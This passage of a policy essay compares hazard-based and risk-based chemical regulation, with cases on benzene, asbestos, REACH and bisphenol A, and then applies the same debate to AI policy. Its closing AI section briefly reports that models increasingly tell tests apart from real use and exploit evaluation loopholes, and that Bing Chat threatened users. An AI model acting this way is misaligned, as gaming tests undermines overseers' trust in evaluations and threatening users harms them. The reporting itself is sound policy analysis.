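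Cut-offs also apply to disinfectants and other biocides, but the biocides law lets the EU approve a substance that meets one if the company shows that the risk from exposure is negligible, that the substance is essential against a serious danger, or that losing it would do society disproportionate harm. Marx-Stoelting and colleagues therefore overstate the problem a little when they object that ethanol, if regulators classified it as toxic to reproduction, would be banned as a disinfectant while remaining legal as an industrial chemical and in drinks.

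A cut-off has no effect until someone decides that a substance has the hazard. Millstone and Clausing (2023), in *Reasons for Reinforcing the Regulation of Chemicals in Europe*, point out that the European Commission took nine years just to set scientific criteria for hormone disruptors. They estimate that the EU had banned very few of about 800 known or suspected disruptors. The pace has not obviously improved. The campaign group PAN Europe, in *More delay in EU’s protection against hazardous pesticides* (2026), complains of more than a year of standstill among the member states' officials who vote on pesticides. The officials did ban buprofezin, a hormone disruptor, in September 2026.

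The Commission now wants to let some pesticide approvals run indefinitely. At present approvals expire, and to renew one the company has to show again that its substance passes the cut-offs. Without an expiry date, someone other than the company would have to start the review. Sandin (2026) reports in *Bekämpningsmedel på obestämd tid* that environmental groups and scientists have criticised the plan, and that the European Parliament postponed a key vote on it in November 2026 because members could not agree on a compromise.

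### Hazard with presumed exposure: REACH's generic route

The EU's REACH law lets regulators restrict a chemical by two routes. The ordinary route requires an "unacceptable risk" to health or the environment that needs action across the EU. The generic route requires only that the chemical has a certain hazard classification and a certain type of use.

The Commission can take the generic route when a substance is in Category 1A or 1B for cancer, gene damage or reproductive harm, and consumers could use it. Nobody has to estimate how much they would absorb. ChemSec's *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2025) defends the reasoning that regulators may assume exposure when a product is widely used, because some people will come into contact with what is in it. The generic route restricts consumer use but leaves factories free to use the substance under other rules, whereas a pesticide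 cut-off keeps a substance out of every field and greenhouse in the EU unless the company can prove an exception.

Under the standing version of the rule, shops generally can't sell the public a liquid or other mixture containing 0.1% or more of a Category 1 carcinogen. Medicines, cosmetics, artists' paints, motor fuels and some other products are exempt, though most of these have their own rules. Petrol, for example, may contain up to 1% benzene, ten times the usual limit, even though benzene causes leukaemia and motorists breathe the vapour whenever they fill up. The rule presumes exposure, so regulators don't have to calculate it, but they still decide case by case which exposures to allow.

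In 2018 the Commission used this route to limit 33 substances in clothes, shoes and other textiles that touch the skin. It considered what was practical when it set the limits, but it did not base them on a risk calculation and did not have to work out how much formaldehyde passes from a shirt into its wearer. It limited formaldehyde to 75 milligrams per kilogram of material, but for three years it allowed 300 in jackets, coats and upholstery because their makers needed more time.

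The ordinary route takes much more work. A member state or ECHA writes a dossier on the hazard, the exposure and the proposed restriction. One ECHA committee then reviews the risk, and another reviews the costs and benefits. The Commission then drafts a law, and the member states vote on it. For many substances, the main question is whether people's estimated exposure exceeds a level that toxicologists consider safe.

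The intake that regulators consider tolerable can change greatly. ChemSec gives the example of bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics. EFSA set the tolerable daily intake at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight in 2006, then cut it to 4 micrograms in 2015 and 0.2 nanograms in 2023, a 250,000-fold reduction. ChemSec treats these cuts as proof that the early figures were far too high. But Germany's BfR looked at much the same evidence in 2023 and arrived at a level 1,000 times higher than EFSA's latest. The safer conclusion is that a specific risk assessment can give very different answers depending on which studies and effects the assessors rely on.

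The evidence that chemicals law demands usually covers one substance at a time. Several substances can each be within their own safe limit but together exceed a safe total. The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) reports a proposal by a group of chemists to account for the chemicals already present where a new one is introduced.

PFAS, the very persistent "forever chemicals" in products from rain jackets to firefighting foam, are the largest test of the ordinary route so far. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) counts about 10,000 of them, with more than 1,400 in production and use, and finds that many are still unregulated. National authorities in five countries formally announced a plan to restrict the whole group in July 2021. ECHA's economic committee adopted its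 final opinion on November 19, 2026, almost five and a half years later, as Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026) notes. dpa-AFX's *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026) reports that ECHA backs a far-reaching restriction. The Commission still has to turn the restriction into law.

The PFAS dossier uses the quantity released as a stand-in for risk. It argues that because PFAS hardly break down, any release adds to a stock that future generations can't remove. It doesn't compare each substance's exposure with a safe level, which would be impossible for thousands of chemicals with little data. Even REACH's risk-based route can therefore rely heavily on hazard.

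### The REACH revision that never came

In 2020 the Commission promised to extend the generic route. According to *Hazard*, an early 2023 paper by the law firm Keller and Heckman, the Commission planned to cover professional as well as consumer uses, and to add hormone disruptors and several kinds of persistent chemical. It also planned to allow exemptions only for "essential uses", no matter how small the risk from other uses.

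The European Commission kept postponing its proposal to revise REACH, the EU's chemicals law. Its internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a first version in September 2025. On April 27, 2026, Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not publish the proposal at all because companies needed legal certainty, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The generic route therefore still covers only the same three hazards, and only in consumer uses.

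The Commission will instead amend REACH's technical annexes through committees of national officials, without reopening the law. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for environment ministers, suggests that the amendments could include new data requirements for recently added hazard classes such as hormone disruption. Regulators also still use the existing routes. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) counts 11 restrictions since 2022 and 6 more in the last stages of evaluation. But in November 2026 ministers postponed revised rules on classification and labelling from 2028 to 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026).

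### Quantified risk: the benzene case

The best-known ruling on how much risk a regulator must prove also concerned benzene. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had good evidence that benzene causes leukaemia, but most of it came from workers who had breathed far more than 10 parts per million. For lower levels, OSHA relied on its general policy of assuming that a carcinogen has no safe level unless one has been shown, and setting the limit as low as industry could feasibly manage. It expected companies to spend about $266 million on equipment, plus running costs, but did not estimate how many cancers the lower limit would prevent.

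In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit by five votes to four, with no majority opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the plurality, reasoned that the law allows OSHA to make workplaces safe and that "safe" doesn't mean free of all risk. He noted that people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to show that the existing limit left workers with a "significant risk" of harm and that a lower one would reduce it.

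Stevens gave two examples of how to judge whether a risk is significant. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it. He did not say where between these figures, which differ by a factor of a million, a risk becomes significant. OSHA has since treated a risk of one in a thousand over a 45-year working life as clearly significant, which leaves open how to treat risks between the two figures.

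He required OSHA to show only that a significant risk was more likely than not, and it could choose cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them. OSHA might have met this standard by fitting a curve to data from heavily exposed workers and extending it down to 10 parts per million.

In 1987 OSHA estimated that exposure over a working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers at 10 parts per million, and about 10 at 1 part per million. It then adopted the same limit of 1 part per million that the Court had struck down. The estimated risk at the old limit of 10 parts per million was nearly a hundred times the level at which Stevens had said a reasonable person might act. The ruling forced OSHA to estimate how much good its rule would do, but it also kept the old limit in place for seven more years.

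The companies also wanted the Court to require that a rule's benefits bear a reasonable relation to its costs. The justices left that question open in 1980 and rejected the requirement a year later, in a case about cotton dust. Once OSHA has shown that a toxic substance poses a significant risk, it must reduce the risk as far as is feasible, without weighing the benefits against the costs.

### Risk weighed against cost and alternatives: the asbestos case

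The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which covers industrial chemicals in the US, allowed the EPA to restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk". The EPA had to weigh that risk against the chemical's benefits and the economic effects of a rule, then choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. The options ranged from a warning label to a complete ban.

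Overwhelming human evidence shows that asbestos causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned nearly all products containing it, in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives over 13 years, depending on how it valued future lives against present ones, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban. The judges did not doubt that asbestos is deadly, but they faulted the EPA for comparing a ban only with doing nothing more. To justify a ban, the agency had to start with the mildest option and show why each one short of a ban would fail. It had not worked out what labels or limits on particular uses would achieve.

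The judges also looked at the costs product by product:

| Asbestos product | Cost of the ban | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | $128–227 million | 3 | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | $23–34 million | 0.32 | $72–106 million |
| Roof coatings | $46–181 million | 3.33 | $14–54 million |

They remarked that swallowed toothpicks could be expected to kill more than a dozen Americans in the same 13 years, about twice as many as these three bans would save. The EPA had also not properly weighed the dangers of substitutes against those of asbestos. Some plastic pipe is made from vinyl chloride, itself a carcinogen, and brakes without asbestos might not stop a car as well.

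Some of this was reasonable, since a regulator who bans one kind of brake ought to know whether the replacement will cause more crashes. The requirement to estimate the costs of every less restrictive option was harder to justify, because almost any measure has a slightly milder version that the agency could have studied but didn't. The EPA made no further attempt to ban an existing chemical under the original section. In the law's first forty years, it restricted only a handful of existing chemicals, including PCBs, which Congress had singled out by name.

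Congress rewrote the statute in June 2016 and removed the phrase "least burdensome". The EPA must now decide, without considering costs, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, the agency must issue a rule that removes that risk, and it considers costs and alternatives only when choosing how to do so. The EPA can exempt a critical use for a limited time if no feasible safer alternative exists. In March 2024, 33 years after the appeals court's ruling, it used these powers to ban chrysotile, the last type of asbestos that American industry still imported, and gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to comply.

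American regulators and companies now argue about whether to assess a chemical as a whole or one use at a time. The 2016 law requires the EPA to judge a chemical "under the conditions of use". The agency at first made a separate finding for each use, but from 2022 it made one finding for the whole chemical. Suppose a solvent has twenty uses, two of them dangerous. Under the earlier approach, the EPA clears eighteen uses and regulates two. Under the whole-chemical approach, it declares that the solvent poses an unreasonable risk and then decides which uses to restrict.

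Under the whole-chemical approach, the EPA still has to find that at least one real use of a chemical exposes people to an unreasonable risk. Being capable of harm is not enough, so Keller and Heckman go too far when they call the approach "akin to a hazard-based approach that ignores risk altogether". They are right that the finding covers a chemical's harmless uses along with its dangerous ones, and that the EPA has claimed the power to regulate activities that do not drive the risk, such as processing a chemical whose danger arises when customers use it.

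In May 2024, the EPA amended its regulations to require a single risk finding for each chemical as a whole. In September 2025, under a new administration, it proposed returning to a separate finding for each use and assuming in more cases that workers wear protective equipment. The proposal would raise the evidence needed for a restriction without changing the statute. A finding that a use is safe can also stop states from restricting that use, so such findings can benefit manufacturers beyond reducing paperwork.

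### Who has to prove it

Often nobody can show either that a chemical is dangerous or that it is safe, and whether it is restricted then depends on who bears the burden of proof.

Suppose a company feeds a chemical to 50 rats and none of them gets a tumour. If the true risk at that dose were 5.8%, a test like this would still come out clean about one time in twenty:

0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

A study in which none of 50 rats develops a tumour can't exclude a risk of nearly 6% at the customary 95% confidence level. With that result, the chemical stays on the market if the regulator has to prove harm, but stays off it if the company has to prove that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, which would take about 3,000 rats without a tumour.

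The slogan of REACH, the EU's chemicals law, is "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with ECHA and supply information on its hazards, with more tests required at higher tonnages. In the United States before 2016, by contrast, the EPA generally needed data before it could order a company to test an existing chemical, because it had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that exposure was substantial. If companies had done no tests, the agency had very little evidence to support either finding. The 2016 reform made it easier for the EPA to order tests and required it to reach a finding on each new chemical before manufacture can begin. Previously, a company could go ahead if the agency had not acted within 90 days.

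Registering a chemical under the "no data, no market" rule doesn't mean that ECHA has approved it or certified it as safe. To restrict it by the ordinary route, regulators still have to show an unacceptable risk themselves, though they can start from the company's data. The rule is also hard to enforce at the border. The Council of the European Union describes 2,603 inspections in 29 countries, which found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration.

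The EU shifts the burden of proof further onto companies for the chemicals it considers of greatest concern. A company must apply for authorisation to keep using one of them after a set date. If it can't show that the risk is adequately controlled, it must show that the benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. In 2016 the Commission authorised the sale of two lead chromate pigments, used in road markings and other bright paints, although some manufacturers said they already had substitutes. Sweden challenged the authorisation, and the EU's General Court annulled it in 2019. The judges held that if doubt remains about whether alternatives exist, the applicant has not proved its case and the Commission must refuse, whereas in the American asbestos case doubt about the alternatives had counted against the regulator. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2021.

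Pesticide law similarly aims to ensure that "industry demonstrates" that its products have no harmful effect on health, as Millstone and Clausing note. They accuse scientists at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), who want proof of risk before new measures, of giving companies the benefit of every doubt. Justice Thurgood Marshall made a similar complaint in his dissent in the benzene case, saying that the ruling placed the burden of medical uncertainty on workers.

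Who should bear the burden of proof is a question of values that no toxicologist can settle. The people harmed by placing it on companies include farmers and patients as well as shareholders. Whoever drafts the rule has to decide whether it would be worse to restrict a safe chemical or to allow a harmful one, and the moral case for acting early depends on that judgment.

The table lists the five thresholds. REACH's ordinary route, which requires evidence of risk and a review of costs, falls somewhere between the last two rows.

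| Threshold | Evidence needed | Who must supply it | Exceptions | Telling decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard alone: Delaney clause (US) | The additive causes cancer in people or animals | The FDA or a petitioner, once the additive is in use; before that, the company must show safety | None for small risks; animal drugs and feed that leave no detectable residue | Red No. 3, banned in 2025 although the FDA thought it safe |
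| Hazard with a narrow exception: pesticide cut-offs (EU) | The substance belongs to a listed hazard class | The company supplies the studies and must prove any exception; EU bodies judge the hazard | Negligible exposure, for some hazards; serious danger to plant health | Mancozeb, refused renewal in 2020 |
| Hazard with presumed exposure: REACH's generic route (EU) | A Category 1A or 1B classification for cancer, gene damage or reproductive harm, and possible consumer use | The Commission | Listed products, such as motor fuels | Limits on 33 substances in textiles, 2018 |
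| Quantified risk: workplace law (US) | A significant risk at current exposures, which the rule would reduce | OSHA | Limits need go only as low as is feasible | Benzene limit, struck down in 1980 and adopted in 1987 |
| Risk weighed against cost and alternatives: TSCA before 2016 (US) | An unreasonable risk, after counting costs and substitutes, and no adequate milder measure | The EPA | PCBs, which Congress restricted by name | Asbestos ban, mostly struck down in 1991 |

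## The argument for acting on hazard before risk is measured

People who want regulators to act on hazard usually appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a danger does not justify ignoring it. Governments and campaigners have endorsed different versions, and the mildest offers little support for acting on hazard.

### Weak and strong precaution

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the standard example of the weak form. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty ..." for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This removes one excuse for inaction but does not require a government to act. A government still complies if it declines to act because the damage would be slight or the measure would cost too much.

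The strong form of the argument comes from the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, which 32 people agreed on in 1998. Most were academics or campaigners, and none represented a chemical company. The statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It does not require the harm to be serious, and it does not mention cost. It also holds that whoever proposes the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

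The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) took a position between the two. According to a press release issued at the time (European Commission, 2000), a precautionary measure must be proportionate to the level of protection the government has chosen, must not discriminate, and must be consistent with similar measures already taken. Officials must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as new data arrive. CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted* quotes the Commission's view that deciding what risk is acceptable is "an entirely political responsibility", and that doing nothing may sometimes be the right answer.

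A regulator could satisfy the Commission with a research project or a recommendation. To justify a ban on hazard alone, advocates need further premises.

### The case, premise by premise

The campaigning organisation ChemSec set out its case in an unsigned paper dated June 1, 2026. Marx-Stoelting and colleagues had published the closest thing to a reply in February, a position paper they drafted at a BfR symposium in Berlin. The 23 authors work for BfR, other public bodies in Germany, France and Britain, and universities and research institutes. Neither paper comes from a neutral observer, since ChemSec campaigns for stricter rules and BfR had spent years arguing over bisphenol A, one of ChemSec's main examples.

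The argument has five premises:

1. Regulators often cannot measure exposure.
2. Some harms have no safe level.
3. Some harms cannot be undone.
4. Measuring a risk takes years, and the harm continues in the meantime.
5. Those who profit from a product should have to show that it is safe.

ChemSec argues for all of these except the last, which comes from the Wingspread statement.

ChemSec again argues that nobody fully knows where a chemical goes between manufacture and disposal. Even a precise estimate of exposure from one use in one setting can miss most of people's contact with the chemical.

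However, toxicologists can measure how much of a chemical is in people without tracing how it got there. The EMA (2023), the EU's medicines agency, describes such a check for bisphenol A in a joint report with EFSA. Modellers calculated how much of the chemical would be in people's urine if they took in the full amount that EFSA then considered tolerable. Large European studies had found less than that, so people's intake was generally below the limit, whatever its sources. This method works only once the chemical is already in people. Exposure data are also often missing because authorities haven't used the methods they have, rather than because no method exists. In the Committee on Toxicity's *Supplementary statement to the COT's position paper on bisphenol A (BPA)* (2026), the British government's advisers note that the latest exposure data are from before 2015.

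ChemSec's premise about safe levels conflates two claims. ChemSec sometimes says that scientists cannot establish a safe level for many of the worst chemicals, and sometimes that no safe level exists. The first claim is weaker and easier to defend, and it is probably enough for the argument, because a regulator can't enforce a threshold that nobody can find. ChemSec also raises the problem of mixtures.

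Marx-Stoelting and colleagues answer that toxicologists already have methods for assessing mixtures. They also reply that regulators can limit the likelihood of harm without a threshold. This is a good reply, because carcinogens with no safe dose still differ in potency. But this requires estimating the risk at low doses, which animal tests do poorly.

Irreversibility is the best of the five premises. Suppose a study of a new chemical will take five years. If the regulator bans the chemical now and the study shows it is safe, the regulator can lift the ban, and society has lost five years of use. If the regulator allows it and the study shows it is harmful, a ban will stop further releases but won't remove what factories and consumers have already released. ChemSec's examples of lasting damage are leaded petrol, asbestos, DDT, PFAS and PCBs (a family of persistent industrial chemicals).

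Reis and Spencer (2019), in *Decision-making under uncertainty in environmental health policy*, cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol as a successful case of early action. Governments agreed to limit the gases suspected of destroying the ozone layer before scientists were sure of the cause. They have since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances, and the ozone layer appears to be recovering. Reis and Spencer connect the protocol with the Wingspread statement, but it fits the Commission's conditions better, because it began with a partial cut in the main gases and governments tightened it repeatedly as the evidence improved.

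This premise covers fewer chemicals than ChemSec would like. The human body clears bisphenol A within about a day, so a ban would reduce people's exposure quickly, although harm already done to a foetus might last. Restrictions can also do permanent harm. Marx-Stoelting and colleagues stress that disinfectants save thousands of lives every day. If a regulator withdraws one and people die of infections as a result, reversing the decision doesn't undo those deaths.

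Bisphenol A illustrates the problem with delay. Scientists found in the 1990s that the chemical leaches out of bottles. The European Commission asked EFSA to reassess it in 2016. EFSA finished in 2023, and the EU adopted a ban on its use in food packaging and other materials that touch food in December 2024. The main transition period ended on July 20, 2026, ten years after the Commission's request, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *EU BPA ban reaches main transition deadline* (2026).

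A hazard rule would not necessarily have been quick. Even under the Delaney clause, the FDA took about 35 years to act on Red No. 3 in food. Regulators can also act provisionally while research continues. In 2018 the EU barred bisphenol A from coatings on food containers for babies and young children, five years before EFSA completed its reassessment. Delay is therefore a good argument for interim measures, but a weaker one for giving up on measurement.

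The argument about the burden of proof rests on fairness and incentives. A company profits from a chemical while other people bear much of the danger. The company also knows its product best. If the product can stay on sale until someone finds evidence of harm, the company has little reason to pay for tests that might find it.

No experiment can prove the absence of danger, so a company that has to prove safety needs to know how much proof is enough. If the law sets no standard, the regulator can always ask for one more study, just as a company can when the burden is on the regulator. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of EU policy, says that consumers and their associations must usually show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Under the precautionary principle, the EU may require the producer to prove the absence of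 danger, but only case by case. Marx-Stoelting and colleagues do not discuss who should bear the burden.

Their main objection is a general one, that hazard-only rules ignore part of the available science. This is true, but exposure data take time and money to collect, and a regulator might reasonably do without them if they would seldom change the decision. The data are most useful when potency and exposure vary widely among chemicals with the same hazard, as they do among carcinogens.

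### Bisphenol A: a safe level that kept moving

Manufacturers use bisphenol A in hard plastics and in the lining of food cans, and small amounts get into food. EFSA has set three limits for bisphenol A since 2006, and BfR set a fourth. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024) traces where these limits came from. The figures below are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day.

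| Agency and year | Effect in animals | Critical dose in animals | Tolerable intake for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2006 | Lower body and organ weight in rats and mice | 5,000 | 50 |
| EFSA, 2015 | Changed kidney weight in mice | 8,960 | 4 |
| EFSA, 2023 | More of one type of immune cell in mice | 0.53 | 0.0002 |
| BfR, 2023 | Lower sperm count in rats | 26 | 0.2 |

Between 2006 and 2015 the critical dose in animals went up, yet the limit for people fell by more than nine-tenths. In 2006 EFSA had simply divided the animal dose by 100. In 2015 it first allowed for differences in how mice and people process the chemical, which turned 8,960 micrograms in mice into the equivalent of 609 in people. It then divided by 150, which included an extra factor of six for gaps in the evidence:

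609 ÷ 150 ≈ 4

The 2023 cut rested on a different kind of experiment. Luo and colleagues gave mice bisphenol A in their drinking water from pregnancy until the young were three weeks old, then counted Th17 cells, immune cells that help fight infection but also contribute to inflammation. In the spleens of female offspring, the share of these cells rose from about 1.2% in the control group to 2.1% at 4.75 micrograms and 3.2% at 47.5. The mice showed no sign of illness. EFSA calculated the dose that would raise the share by 40%, converted it to a human equivalent of 0.0082 micrograms, divided by 50 and rounded up to 0.0002.

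Several official bodies rejected this limit. The EMA accepted that the cells had increased but wanted evidence that the increase leads to disease. BfR made the same objection and criticised the experiment. The mice lived in cages made of polycarbonate, which is made from bisphenol A, so they may have taken in more than the recorded dose. A large American study had given rats up to 25,000 micrograms a day throughout their lives, tested for more than 530 possible immune effects and found no harm. Leist and colleagues, writing for a commission of the German Research Foundation, added that no independent laboratory had confirmed the result and that the raw data were not available. In June 2026 the UK's Committee on Toxicity also sided with BfR.

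EFSA answered some of this by noting that Th17 cells are involved in psoriasis and some forms of asthma, and that more recent studies had found effects in mice at similar doses. The American study had not looked for Th17 cells in mice. Some academic scientists also supported EFSA, arguing in *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* that the weight of evidence clearly favoured the cut. The two EU agencies met in November 2022 but could not settle their differences. They disagree about whether an early change in the body counts as harm before anyone has shown that it makes an animal or a person ill.

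The 1,000-fold gap between BfR's limit and EFSA's has two sources. The agencies chose different animal effects, which accounts for a factor of about 50, since BfR's critical dose was 26 micrograms and EFSA's was 0.53. The remaining factor of 20 comes from how each agency converted the animal dose into a limit for people. BfR objected that EFSA based its conversion on a study that took blood from only one or two mice at a time, and only for an hour after the dose.

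Data from 2008 to 2012 put European adults' intake from food at roughly 0.1 to 0.4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. That is at most a tenth of EFSA's 2015 limit, between half and twice BfR's limit, and 500 to 2,000 times EFSA's 2023 limit. Whether an ordinary diet counted as safe therefore depended on which agency set the limit and when.

ChemSec concludes that the EU should have banned bisphenol A decades ago because of its toxicity and widespread use. The record partly supports this. The EU's classification of bisphenol A for reproductive harm was more stable than the limits. It changed only once in those years, in 2016, when the EU moved the chemical from suspected to presumed reproductive toxicant. The choice of limit also mattered less to the final decision than the dispute over it suggests. The EU banned bisphenol A in food packaging after EFSA's opinion, and the UK's Food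 Standards Agency (2025) also proposed a ban, although its own advisers think EFSA's limit is far too low.

But this case doesn't show that every calculated limit is this unstable, or that the true safe level must be near the bottom of the range. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed the sperm studies that BfR had used and kept its old no-effect dose of 5,000 micrograms, the figure EFSA had started from in 2006. The agencies disagreed mainly about which changes in an animal count as harm, a question regulators also have to answer under a hazard-based rule.

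### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He thinks the weak form is sensible but adds little, because hardly anyone demands certainty before acting. The strong form requires regulators to take precautions against any activity that might do harm. Regulating and doing nothing might also do harm, so the strong form forbids both of them as well as the product.

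With bisphenol A in can linings, the strong principle rules out every option, because each raises some threat of harm. If a regulator bans the chemical, manufacturers will need something else. One substitute was bisphenol S, which the EU has since classified as toxic to reproduction. A Dutch government institute that listed alternatives in 2016 acknowledged that most of them lacked proper toxicity data. Leaving the cans unlined would let the metal corrode and the food spoil.

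Sunstein gives a psychological explanation for why people overlook the risks that a ban would create. They think of the danger in the news, and they fear losing what they have more than they value what they might gain. The precautionary principle then seems to give clear advice only because its users have left out some of the risks.

The Wingspread statement calls for an examination of all the alternatives, including no action, which implies that a regulator has to compare them. But it gives no rule for choosing when every alternative carries a threat.

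The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) limits the precautionary principle to a small class of cases. Gardiner borrowed the conditions from John Rawls's account of when it is rational to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This choice makes sense when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, when they care little about what they could gain beyond the cautious option, and when the other options could end in catastrophe. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, so that a regulator can't invoke just any disaster somebody has imagined.

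The ozone layer nearly meets these conditions. Nobody in the early 1980s could put a reliable probability on severe ozone loss, cheaper spray cans were a small gain to give up, and the worst case was dreadful. Bisphenol A doesn't meet them, because toxicologists have a good deal of data on it and the suspected harms, though serious for those affected, are not catastrophic. Gardiner's version therefore avoids Sunstein's objection but supports few of the hazard-based rules in chemicals law. Sunstein accepts a similar principle for catastrophes. Because the catastrophe must be realistic, somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough to show that it is.

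Daniel Steel, another philosopher, keeps the principle for ordinary cases in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that any usable version has to specify how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be and what precaution follows. The precaution must then be proportionate, which for Steel means that the same version of the principle, applied to the precaution itself, doesn't forbid it (consistency), and that no less burdensome measure that passes this test would do (efficiency).

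Suppose a regulator's rule is "ban anything that might conceivably harm health". It bans bisphenol A, but also every substitute and the unlined can, so it fails the test of consistency. The regulator then changes the rule to require better evidence: "ban a chemical from food packaging if sound animal studies show reproductive harm at doses near those people receive". BfR's figures would arguably justify banning bisphenol A under this rule. The ban is consistent as long as manufacturers have a substitute without similar evidence against it.

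This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, and it explains why laws such as the EU's pesticide cut-offs can work, because they list particular hazards and specify how strong the evidence must be. A weakness is that a substitute may have no evidence against it because nobody has tested it, and a rule that depends on evidence of harm will then favour the chemical that scientists know least about. The EU dealt with this partly by extending its ban on bisphenol A to other hazardous bisphenols with a similar structure.

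### The same dispute over AI

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to interpret. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts guided the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

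Waiting to measure risk may not produce good evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

Some politicians and researchers have asked for stronger evidence before governments act. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, saying that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. The same year Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen colleagues argued that evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments make heavy policy commitments.

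Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the available evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and past experience can't reveal a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

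They also recall that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, and they point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company ties that it did not disclose. This is a fair reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't show that its argument is wrong. AI research can also be biased toward reporting hazards, because a security researcher who hijacks an agent has something to publish, while one who tries for a month and fails may not.

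The most useful part of their paper distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Of the fifteen process measures they list, by their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government institute to study AI risks.

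They call the cost of such paperwork practically negligible compared with the dangers. That is plausible for a company that trains frontier models, but less so for a small firm if the thresholds are badly drawn. They reply to critics that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily.

Bommasani and a slightly larger group restated the case for evidence-based policy in July 2025, this time listing several authors' company ties. They agreed that industries had misused demands for evidence to justify inaction, and they asked governments to generate evidence rather than only wait for it. They proposed incentives to test models before release, public disclosure of safety practices, monitoring for harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who attack a model in good faith. They also suggested "if-then" rules, in which people who disagree about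 whether some evidence will appear settle in advance what a government should do if it does.

The two groups largely agree on these measures, and Bommasani and Casper both helped write the *International AI Safety Report*. California has moved in the same direction. A year after his veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

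The two groups differ mostly in emphasis. Bommasani's group wants policy to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. Casper's group warns that forecasts of marginal risk are always partly speculative, so a government that insists on knowing the marginal risk before it acts could wait indefinitely.

The premise that exposure can't be measured is weaker for AI agents than for chemicals, because software can log every web page an agent reads and every action it takes, whereas nobody can log each molecule that leaves a can lining. But developers and deployers hold those logs, and a transparency index published in 2024 found that major AI companies disclosed less about how people use their released models than about any other subject it covered. Requiring companies to share such records would be process regulation,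 while barring an agent from sending email would be substantive regulation. Casper and colleagues' argument therefore supports compulsory reporting of hijacked agents more firmly than it supports removing the agents' permissions.

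## The cost of restricting what would have done little harm

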